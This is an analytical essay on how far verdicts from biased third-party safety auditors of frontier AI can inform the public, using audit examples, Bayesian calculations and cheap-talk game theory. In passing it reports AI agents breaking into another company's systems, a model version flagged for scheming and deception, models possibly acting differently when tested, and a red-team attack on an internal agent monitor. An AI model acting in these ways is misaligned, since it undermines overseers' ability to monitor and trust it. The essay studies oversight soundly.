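# How far biased third-party audits can convey safety information about frontier AI systems

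## What a frontier AI safety audit is, and where an auditor's interests can lie

In a frontier AI safety audit, an outside body examines a developer's most capable AI systems or its safety practices. It then reports a verdict, which may be a pass, a fail or a stated level of risk. Other industries have long used outside audits. Accountants inspect the books of listed firms, laboratories test food and electrical goods, and people who will never see the evidence rely on the results. AI audits are new and mostly voluntary, although some American states have begun to legislate on them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. Auditors have fees, business ties and convictions that may lead them to prefer one verdict to another, so readers have to work out how far to trust the verdict they give.

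*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The public can use many of these systems, but can't learn whether they are safe by using them or by reading what their developers publish. Published test results rarely give the exact test conditions, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and outsiders can't see whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the riskiest systems are never released to the public, because the developer runs them only internally or gives a few customers a version with fewer safeguards. Developers also have good reason to keep some details secret, such as an analysis of how someone might build a biological weapon with their model. Systems also keep changing, and a test result no longer describes the current system once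 the developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.

### Four kinds of audit

The narrowest kind of audit is the model evaluation, in which outsiders test a particular model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let METR query the finished model and a "railfree" version through a programming interface, and showed it the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers. METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

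In a review of a developer's own risk report, the auditor judges whether the evidence supports an argument the company has already written. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, in part because an internal survey of model use had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic's argument also rested substantially on non-public evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the reviewers did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the published report.

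An audit of the whole organization covers every model the company runs, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues prefer this scope because an auditor can assess the flagship product correctly and still miss risks elsewhere in the company. For example, a thief might copy the model from a poorly guarded server even if the public service is well guarded. No full example of such an audit exists yet. The closest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which each participating developer supplied its most capable internal models and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one, after the participants had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

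Embedded evaluation places the auditor inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Embedding does not guarantee a thorough audit, however. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved, and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

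Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thorough an audit is. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
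| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
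| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and negligence but is much less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1, recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judged AAL-4 infeasible for now. The levels mainly grade evidence, and an auditor with excellent evidence can still want to report something other than what it shows. The proposal does tighten the rules on independence as the levels rise, though, and from AAL-3 up the audited company can't fund the audit itself.

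### What the developer, the auditor and the public want

A favourable verdict helps the developer release and sell its systems, but a pass from an auditor nobody trusts won't win over customers or insurers. The developer therefore has some reason to accept a strict auditor. But it also wants secrecy, which makes a strict auditor less welcome. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control in the autumn of 2026 over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information without claiming approval over the full text. One of Reuters' sources observed that a trade secret can also be the fact a reader needs to judge the risk.

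The public (here including users, insurers, investors and legislators) wants to know the true level of risk. A false pass exposes it to accidents and misuse, while a false fail keeps useful systems from reaching it. The auditor generally wants to be right, but it also wants to stay in business, keep its reputation and see its view of AI prevail. These interests can conflict with the public's need for an accurate assessment.

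An auditor is biased when the conclusion it wants the public to act on differs from the one that would serve the public best. A lenient auditor is biased towards passing systems, and a strict auditor towards failing them. At least six kinds of interest can bias an auditor, some towards leniency and others towards strictness.

When the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a financial incentive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues observe that even if the contract fixes the fee regardless of the result, the auditor may still suspect that getting the next contract depends on a favourable finding.

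Equity can bias an auditor towards leniency or strictness. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if it owns shares in the developer or the developer owns part of it, and a reason to be strict if the developer's rival owns part of it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, one of Goodfire's owners would profit from a bad verdict on OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case is evidence of a possible incentive to be strict, but not of how Goodfire has behaved.

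An auditor that does other business with the developer usually has a reason to be lenient, because an unwelcome verdict could lose it that business as well as the audit contract. Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies. An auditor may also judge its own work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire's plan to use its platform at OpenAI to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", and a firm that has helped to repair a system has a reason to find the repair sound. An auditor that sells safety tools to the whole industry has a reason to be harsh instead, because alarming findings help it sell those tools.

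The interest evaluators mention most readily is their dependence on continued access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its need for non-public models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalled evaluators telling her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Developers can have this influence without threatening anyone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might end their access to it. This pressure encourages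 leniency, and banning fees does not remove it.

Personal ties usually make auditors more lenient too, though a former employee who left on bad terms may be stricter. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff. Bak-Coleman describes an assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The disclosure checklist in AEF-1, a standard drawn up by a group of evaluation organizations, covers only simultaneous employment, so the evaluators could truthfully answer "No" despite these discussions. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organizations where most experts have met.

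Believing that AI is dangerous, or being known for saying so, gives an auditor reason to be strict. A person who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe will tolerate many false alarms to prevent one miss, perhaps more than the public would choose, and an organization known for its warnings loses credibility if the danger proves slight. Auditors whose belief is correct, and who weigh the harms as the public would, have no leaning from it under the definition above. Outsiders disagree about how to interpret this interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces much of the evaluators' funding to effective altruism, a movement whose charities give heavily to work on existential risk. He treats the money as a tie to the industry because some of the donors also invest in AI companies. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could instead expect the same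 donors to bias evaluators towards alarm. An evaluator's convictions also don't determine what they will report. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for very long-term goals.

Existing rules prohibit only some of these interests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators that are owned or governed by frontier companies, do significant other business with them, or receive any reward that depends on their findings. It asks that other conflicts be disclosed and mitigated. An auditor can have several interests at once, and its bias is their net effect, so a list of its ties may not be enough to tell even which way it leans.

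### Wrong verdicts without a leaning

An unbiased auditor can still reach the wrong verdict if it is incompetent and misreads its own tests. If its mistakes are random, it will fail some safe systems and pass some dangerous ones.

Limited access tends to make audits err toward leniency. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although the two had agreed on five. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An auditor will miss many faults in four days, so one that passes any model in which it finds no faults will look lenient to outsiders, even if it would have reported a danger had it found one.

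Deception by the developer also tends to produce false passes. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on. If Anthropic had answered falsely, METR could have reached a wrong conclusion even with sound reasoning.

One way to separate these causes is to imagine that the auditor learns the true level of risk. An incompetent, hurried or deceived auditor would then correct the verdict, while a biased one would still want the public to act on a different level of risk. Critics often confuse the causes. Mother Jones, for instance, took OpenAI's power to choose which staff Apollo Research may speak to, and to withhold some information from it, as a sign that the assessments were not independent. Those terms limit what Apollo can find, but by themselves they are not evidence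 of what Apollo would like to report. The causes can still reinforce each other, since an auditor eager to be invited back may accept terms that another would refuse.

### Common knowledge and the reader's problem

How a reader should treat an auditor's bias depends on who knows about it. Suppose that an auditor holds shares in a developer and that two insurers are deciding whether to cover the developer's systems. If each insurer learns of the shares privately, both know, but neither knows that the other does, and the auditor may think that neither knows. If the auditor instead announces the holding at a meeting with both insurers, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. An auditor who thinks the shares are secret will expect the insurers to believe a passing result. One who knows that the insurers will discount the result may use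 stronger language to compensate, and insurers who expect this will discount the stronger language too.

The reader's problem can now be put exactly. Let p be the probability that a reader gives, before the audit, to the system's being dangerous. An auditor with leaning b reports verdict v. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability q:

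q = p × P(v | dangerous, b) / [p × P(v | dangerous, b) + (1 − p) × P(v | safe, b)]

Here P(v | dangerous, b) is the probability that an auditor with leaning b reports v when the system is dangerous, and P(v | safe, b) is the probability that it reports v when the system is safe. Incompetence, limited access and deception also change these two probabilities, so the reader has to allow for them as well as for the leaning. The question is how far a verdict from such an auditor should move a rational reader from p to q, both when b is common knowledge and when it is hidden or in dispute.

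## What a pass or a fail tells the public when the auditor's leaning is known

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous and 900 are safe, so a reader who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 10% chance of being dangerous. Three auditors of similar competence, whose leanings are publicly known, examine all 1,000. They differ mainly in how much doubt they accept before they fail a system. The neutral auditor passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the dangerous ones. The lenient auditor passes 99% of the safe systems and 60% of the dangerous ones, and the strict auditor passes 60% of the safe systems and 2% of the dangerous ones.

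| Auditor | Safe systems it passes (of 900) | Dangerous systems it passes (of 100) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 891 | 60 | 6.3% | 82% |
| Neutral | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 64% |
| Strict | 540 | 2 | 0.4% | 21% |

The last two columns come from simple counting. The lenient auditor passes 951 systems, and 60 of those (6.3%) are dangerous. It fails 49, and 40 of those (82%) are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answers, and it is easier to use with odds than with probabilities:

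odds of danger after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Here the odds of danger before the audit are 1 to 9. A fail from the lenient auditor has a likelihood ratio of 40% / 1% = 40, so the odds rise to 40 to 9, which is again a probability of 82%. A fail from the strict auditor has a ratio of 98% / 40% = 2.45, so the odds rise to 2.45 to 9, or 21%. The ratio for a pass is below 1, at about 0.61 from the lenient auditor, 0.21 from the neutral one and 0.03 from the strict one. If an auditor passes everything, its pass has a ratio of exactly 1 and readers learn nothing from it.

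A verdict against the auditor's leaning is therefore the strongest evidence the auditor can give. A lenient auditor wants to pass systems, so it fails one only when the evidence is overwhelming. Such a verdict need not be rare. The strict auditor passes 542 of the 1,000 systems, and its pass is still strong evidence because it lets through so few dangerous ones. However, the same leaning that makes a lenient auditor's fail so convincing also makes its pass nearly worthless as evidence.

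Readers also have to distinguish an auditor's verdict on a company's argument from its verdict on the risk. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had given too little support for its claim of very low risk from automated research, and that it had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR depends on Anthropic for access, so this criticism went against METR's interest and is good evidence that the argument was weak. But METR also agreed that the risk was very low, and that agreement served its interest. If access is METR's main source of bias, its review should greatly lower a reader's opinion of Anthropic's argument and only slightly lower their estimate of the danger.

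### The best auditor depends on the risk the public accepts

Evidence has practical value only if it can change a decision. Suppose the public will accept a system if the chance that it is dangerous is at most 1%. Before an audit, that chance is 10%, so the public would refuse every system. A pass from the lenient or the neutral auditor doesn't bring the chance down to 1%, so the public would still refuse. Only a pass from the strict auditor, which lowers the chance to 0.4%, changes the decision. If the public will instead accept a risk of up to 8%, a pass from any of the three is enough.

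However, the three auditors are not equally useful to a public that accepts a risk of up to 8%. Accepting that risk means treating one dangerous system let through as 11.5 times as bad as one safe system refused (92 / 8), so if each safe system refused counts as a loss of 1, each dangerous system let through counts as a loss of 11.5. Without an audit, the public refuses everything and loses 900. If it follows the lenient auditor, it lets through 60 dangerous systems and refuses 9 safe ones, for a loss of 699. The loss is 383 with the strict auditor and 275 with the neutral one.

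Repeating this calculation for other levels of risk shows that the strict auditor is the best of the three for a public that accepts a risk of between 0.4% and about 5%. The neutral auditor is best from about 5% to about 53%, and the lenient auditor from about 53% to 82%. People might well accept a 53% risk of a minor harm, such as a chatbot sometimes being rude, but nobody would accept that risk of a catastrophe.

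An auditor called "neutral" can therefore still be biased, because bias depends on what would serve the public best. If the public accepts only a 1% risk, the neutral auditor is too lenient and the strict one comes closest to being unbiased.

### Calvert's argument for biased advice

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, gave the classic argument that a rational person may prefer a biased adviser. It has four premises:

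1. A decision-maker has two options, such as approving a project or refusing it, and chooses the one with the higher expected value.
2. Advice is imperfect. The adviser reduces complicated knowledge to a recommendation, which may be wrong.
3. The decision-maker already favours one of the options.
4. The decision-maker knows which option each adviser favours.

Calvert showed that, under conditions he considered reasonable, a decision-maker should consult advisers who share their predisposition. If such an adviser recommends the option they both lean against, the decision-maker has good reason to change course. An adviser with the opposite predisposition would recommend that option anyway, so the decision-maker learns little from hearing it. Calvert did not assume that biased advice costs less or that anyone enjoys hearing it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the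 argument to foreign policy and concluded that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model so that the adviser also chooses strategically what to say. Suppose a project is worth 4 + x to a minister, where x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Without advice, she goes ahead because she expects to gain 4. An adviser knows x but can only call the project good or bad.

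A hostile adviser, to whom the project is worth −5 + x, calls it bad whenever x is below 5. When the minister hears "bad", she works out that x averages −2.5, still expects to gain 1.5, and goes ahead. She would also go ahead if he said "good", so his advice is useless to her. An adviser who values the project exactly as she does calls it bad only when x is below −4. In that case x averages −7, so she expects to lose 3 and cancels the project. Consulting this adviser raises her expected gain from 4 to 4.9. An adviser with no leaning either way, to whom the project is worth x, would raise it to 4.5.

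A cautious public is in the opposite position to the minister, because it is inclined to refuse and needs a strict auditor's pass to change its mind. But in Letterie and Swank's model, the best adviser shares the minister's preferences rather than being more enthusiastic than she is. Such an adviser isn't biased in the sense that matters for audits. So the argument gives a cautious public a reason to choose a cautious auditor over one whose preferences lie between the public's and the developer's, but no reason to want an auditor whose aims differ from its own.

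The result also holds for other kinds of bias. Montanari and Nunnari (2019), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, study sources that report the truth when they know it and their favourite answer when they don't. A source that favours "dangerous" will say "safe" only if it knows the system is safe, so a "safe" verdict from it is conclusive. They find that a rational person choosing between two equally reliable sources does better with the one biased towards what that person already believes.

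One drawback of this advice is that people who follow it could keep disagreeing for a long time, even if nobody misreads a verdict. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, points out that people who choose like-minded advisers will mostly hear their existing opinions confirmed, even if each choice is rational. People who expect AI systems to be dangerous would listen to strict auditors and hear many fails, while those who expect them to be safe would listen to lenient auditors and hear many passes.

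### How people treat sources they know to be biased

Some readers adjust for a known leaning. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) found that newspaper endorsements influenced American voters less when they matched the paper's politics. Nieman Lab (2008) reports their estimate that the *Dallas Morning News* had only a 17% chance of endorsing Al Gore for president in 2000. It endorsed George W. Bush, and fewer than 1% of its readers changed their minds. The *Denver Post* had a 35% chance of endorsing Gore and did so, while the *Chicago Sun-Times* endorsed Bush despite an estimated 58% chance of endorsing Gore. According to Brown University's summary, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), each of these two endorsements won over about 3% of readers. Both surprises were mild, so they don't show how far readers would move if a firmly lenient auditor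 failed a system.

Small investors adjust for a known bias much less than large ones do. Stock analysts tend to recommend buying, especially if their employer has business ties to the company. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large institutional traders allowed for this bias. They did not react unusually to a "buy", and they sold on a "hold", which is bad news from an optimistic analyst. Small traders bought on a "buy", did nothing on a "hold", and lost money as a result. An insurer could likewise see a lukewarm pass from a lenient auditor as a warning, while an ordinary user might see only a pass.

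People also have trouble choosing between biased sources. In *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2021), participants guessed which of two states was true after consulting one of two sources with opposite biases. The source biased towards a participant's expectations was more useful in some versions, and the source biased against them was more useful in others. Participants often chose the less useful source, most commonly because they looked for confirmation whether or not it helped. So Calvert's advice can match a habit that people follow even when it is a mistake.

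### Readers may know the direction of a leaning but not its size

Calvert's fourth premise is harder to satisfy in AI auditing than in the example, where readers know each auditor's error rates. Auditors can reveal that they lean one way without revealing how far. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR still stood by its conclusions. Readers can infer that the relationships probably made the report somewhat kinder, but they can't tell whether the difference was a few adjectives or a whole level of risk. Contracts might help readers judge, but the public rarely sees their terms, as Brundage and colleagues note.

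The size of the auditor's leaning matters most when a verdict goes against it. Such a verdict is strong evidence only because the auditor almost never gives it by mistake, so a small increase in that error rate can remove much of its strength. If the strict auditor passes 6% of dangerous systems instead of 2%, the chance that a system it passes is dangerous rises from 0.4% to 1.1%, and a public that accepts at most 1% should refuse the system. If the lenient auditor wrongly fails 5% of safe systems instead of 1%, the chance that a system it fails is dangerous drops from 82% to 47%.

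More audits would not necessarily settle public disagreement about whether a system is safe. In *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, Richard Suen (2025) shows that people who disagree about how biased a public source is can keep disagreeing about the facts, even when they have plenty of information and apply Bayes' rule correctly. A reader who expects heavy bias can attribute each new pass to that bias, while one who expects little bias counts it as further evidence of safety.

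The direction of an auditor's bias can also be uncertain when its interests conflict. In May 2025 Anthropic published the advice of Apollo Research, an institute it had engaged to test an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model. Wiggers (2025) reported in *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic’s Claude* that Apollo recommended against deploying that version because of its tendency to scheme and deceive. Apollo was working for Anthropic, which is a reason to be lenient, but it also specializes in finding deception, which may be a reason to be strict. With the rates in the example, a fail from a lenient auditor would mean an 82% chance of danger, compared with only 21% for a fail from a strict one.

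### Auditors' error rates are almost impossible to measure

Learning an auditor's error rates from its record takes many audits. A public that accepts a 1% risk can rely on the strict auditor's pass only if that auditor passes fewer than about 5.5% of dangerous systems. To be 95% confident of this, the public would have to see the auditor examine more than 50 dangerous systems and fail all of them. If one system in ten is dangerous, that would take more than 500 audits, and someone would eventually have to find out whether each system was dangerous.

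Very few such audits take place. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists one industry-wide risk report, one evaluation of a model before release and a handful of reviews of company risk assessments. Some of the most important documents get no outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request one for the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

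The public usually doesn't find out whether the auditor was right. If an auditor says that the risk of a catastrophe is very low and no catastrophe follows, the auditor may have been right or the public may have been lucky. Experience after release still provides some evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage human efforts. METR agreed, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But a few weeks without incident are better evidence about frequent, visible harms than about rare or hidden ones.

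Fails are even harder to check, since a developer may never release the system that failed. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later one. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again for the final tests. Nobody will find out how the early version would have behaved in public use, and without a second test, readers can't tell whether Apollo would have passed the released version.

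### An auditor can criticize a system in order to look strict

If readers trust a strict auditor's pass more, a lenient auditor gains by looking strict, for example by adding minor criticisms to every pass. If those criticisms are equally likely for safe and dangerous systems, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that a system is dangerous after the lenient auditor's pass is still 6.3%. A reader who takes the criticisms as a sign of strictness will put that chance at 0.4%, which is too low by a factor of about 17.

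An honest auditor may be tempted to do the same. The economist Stephen Morris analysed an adviser who wants what the decision-maker wants but fears looking biased. She has a reason to lie to protect her reputation, and if she cares enough about it, her advice conveys no information. An auditor afraid of seeming too friendly to developers could therefore find fault with a system it privately considers safe.

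METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit the outward pattern. METR (2025) objected in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might be reasoning towards harmful ends undetected by Anthropic's tests, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. In March 2026, METR found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and worried that the newer model might behave differently when it recognized a test. It again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. The May 2026 review was the harshest of the three, but METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

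This record is too short to show whether METR is lenient. At the example's rates, and if the three reviews were independent, the lenient auditor would pass all three 86% of the time, the neutral one 67% and the strict one 16%. The record is some evidence against strictness, but it barely distinguishes leniency from neutrality. The models reviewed were also closely related, so the three verdicts provide less information than independent ones would.

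Another, innocent explanation is that Anthropic argued badly for true conclusions. In May 2026, METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the company's original evidence alone, and that it agreed because of its own later evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. An auditor looking for an excuse to pass the company would have had little reason to volunteer its doubts about the original evidence. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which used only public evidence and so needed no access from Anthropic, also criticized the company's argument, in this case for relying heavily on a few experts' subjective judgments about chemical and biological weapons, but considered its conclusion likely to be right.

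A reader can learn more from criticism that puts the developer's plans at risk, such as advice to delay a release, because a lenient auditor would be reluctant to give it just to look independent. But even a history of such criticism does not guarantee that the next verdict will be accurate. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel showed that someone with hidden motives can gain by being reliable for a long time and then exploiting that reputation once. An auditor would be most tempted to mislead the public when the stakes are highest, which is also when the public most needs an accurate verdict.

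## How much an auditor's unverifiable opinion can convey

An audit report usually combines test results, which other experts could in principle check, with an unverifiable overall opinion such as "the risk is low". Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't check it. The three auditors in the earlier example had fixed error rates, so readers could correct for their biases. But an auditor giving an unverifiable opinion can choose its words for their effect on readers, and readers who know its bias will expect this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an opinion can still convey.

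### Why the auditor can't credibly report an exact level of safety

In the simplest version of the model, a system's safety, s, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). The auditor knows s, but the public doesn't. After hearing the auditor's opinion, the public chooses a level of trust, a, also from 0 to 1, which might represent how widely it lets people use the system. The public wants its trust to match the system's safety, so its loss is (a − s)². A lenient auditor wants the public to act as if the system were safer by b than it is, so the auditor's loss is (a − s − b)². Everything except s is common knowledge, including b.

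Suppose b is 0.04 and the auditor reports an exact number. If the public believes the number, an auditor that finds a safety of 0.50 will report 0.54, because that leads the public to the level of trust the auditor wants. But the public knows b, so it will subtract 0.04 from every report. The auditor will then report 0.58, the public will subtract 0.08, and so on. The auditor always gains by adding 0.04 more than the public subtracts, so honest exact reports can't last.

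A vaguer report can be stable because it rules out small exaggerations. If the auditor can say only "lower" or "upper", an auditor that wants slightly more trust than "lower" would bring may find that "upper" brings far too much. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the possible levels of safety divide into ranges and the auditor in effect reports only which range the system is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem stands.

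### How many ranges the auditor can report

The number of ranges depends on the auditor's bias. Two neighbouring ranges can be written as r to t and t to u.

1. When the public hears that safety lies in a range, its best response is the midpoint, because every value in the range is equally likely. It therefore chooses (r + t)/2 or (t + u)/2.
2. An auditor that finds a safety of exactly t must be indifferent between the two reports. If it preferred the upper one, so would an auditor that found slightly less than t, and that auditor would misreport. The level of trust it wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints: t + b = (r + 2t + u)/4.
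3. Rearranging gives u − t = (t − r) + 4b, so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b.
4. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1, which gives NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.
5. L has to be greater than 0, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.48 for two ranges and 1.44 for three, so the auditor can report at most two. The lower range has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. An auditor that finds a safety of exactly 0.26 wants a trust level of 0.38. Reporting the lower range would produce a trust level of 0.13 and reporting the upper one 0.63, each 0.25 away from what it wants. An auditor that finds 0.20 prefers the lower report and one that finds 0.30 prefers the upper, so neither has a reason to lie.

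Without an audit, the public would choose a trust level of 0.5, and its average loss would be the variance of s, which is 1/12. With the audit, the share of this variance that remains is the sum of the cubed lengths of the ranges. For b = 0.12 that is 0.26³ + 0.74³ = 0.42, so the opinion removes 58% of the variance. The same calculation for other leanings gives:

| Leaning b | Most ranges possible | Boundaries between ranges | Variance removed |
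|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

An auditor with a small leaning can therefore convey a lot, even though nobody can check what it says, but one with a leaning of 0.25, which wants a system of safety 0.50 to receive a trust level of 0.75, can convey nothing. The exact figures assume that all levels of safety are equally likely and that the leaning is the same at every level. But a real auditor that fears being linked to a catastrophe may be less lenient about very dangerous systems than about moderately risky ones.

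The percentages are also upper limits, because the same leaning allows equilibria with fewer ranges. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that there is always one in which the messages contain no information. In that equilibrium, the public is right to ignore the auditor's arbitrary words, which leaves the auditor no reason to choose them carefully. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they had to choose before the auditor learned s. That is a reason to expect this equilibrium, but a new auditor and a suspicious public may not reach it.

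The auditor also suffers from its lack of credibility. If an auditor with b = 0.04 could commit to reporting s exactly, the public would choose a = s and the auditor's loss would be b², or 0.0016. Without that commitment, its average loss in the best equilibrium is 0.0148, about nine times as much. A lenient auditor can therefore have a selfish reason to accept rules that make it harder to mislead the public.

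### A lenient auditor's bad news is precise and its good news is vague

Because each range is longer than the one below it, a lenient auditor can be much more specific about dangerous systems than about safe ones. With b = 0.04, its worst report means that safety is between 0 and 0.01, while its best report means that safety is anywhere between 0.51 and 1. A strict auditor can instead be more specific about safe systems. In the earlier example, a verdict against the auditor's leaning was strong evidence because of the assumed error rates, whereas here the same pattern follows from the auditor's incentives alone.

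A biased auditor can't convey more by using finer wording. An auditor with b = 0.12 could use a ten-point scale, but a rational reader would learn only whether safety was above or below 0.26. METR called the sabotage risk from Anthropic's models "low" in one review and "very low" in the next. A reader who thinks METR is noticeably lenient shouldn't assume that the second phrase means less risk than the first, since both may convey only that safety is above the same threshold.

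### An auditor that wants approval whatever it finds

In Crawford and Sobel's model, even a lenient auditor doesn't want the public to trust a very dangerous system completely. But an auditor whose largest client would leave after any bad verdict might want complete trust even then. Its motives would be state-independent, meaning that what it wants the public to do doesn't depend on how safe the system is.

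The public learns nothing from a single overall rating by such an auditor, because if one rating led to more trust than another, the auditor would always give that one. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) reach the same conclusion in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* about a think tank that wants a lawmaker to pass a reform. If there is only one reform to discuss, neither side can do better than it would with no information.

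An auditor that examines several risks can still credibly compare them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) proved this in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* for advisers whose preferences don't depend on the facts they report. Suppose an auditor has studied a model's potential for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. The two risks are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the public's estimate of each before the audit is 1/2. The auditor wants the public to think both are low, and it cares about them equally. If it says the cyber risk is greater, the estimates become 2/3 for cyber and 1/3 for biology. If it says the opposite, the estimates swap. They add up to 1 in both cases, so the auditor gains nothing by lying.

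The ranking removes a third of the variance in the public's estimate of each risk, which could help the public decide where to put safeguards first. But it contains no information about the total, which the public still expects to be 1. The ranking is credible only because it doesn't change that expectation. With more risks, an auditor could in principle reveal almost everything about their relative sizes, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh show for an auditor that gives each risk a fixed weight. It still couldn't credibly report the weighted total, so readers should ignore its opinion that "overall risk is low".

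#### When the auditor cares more about one risk

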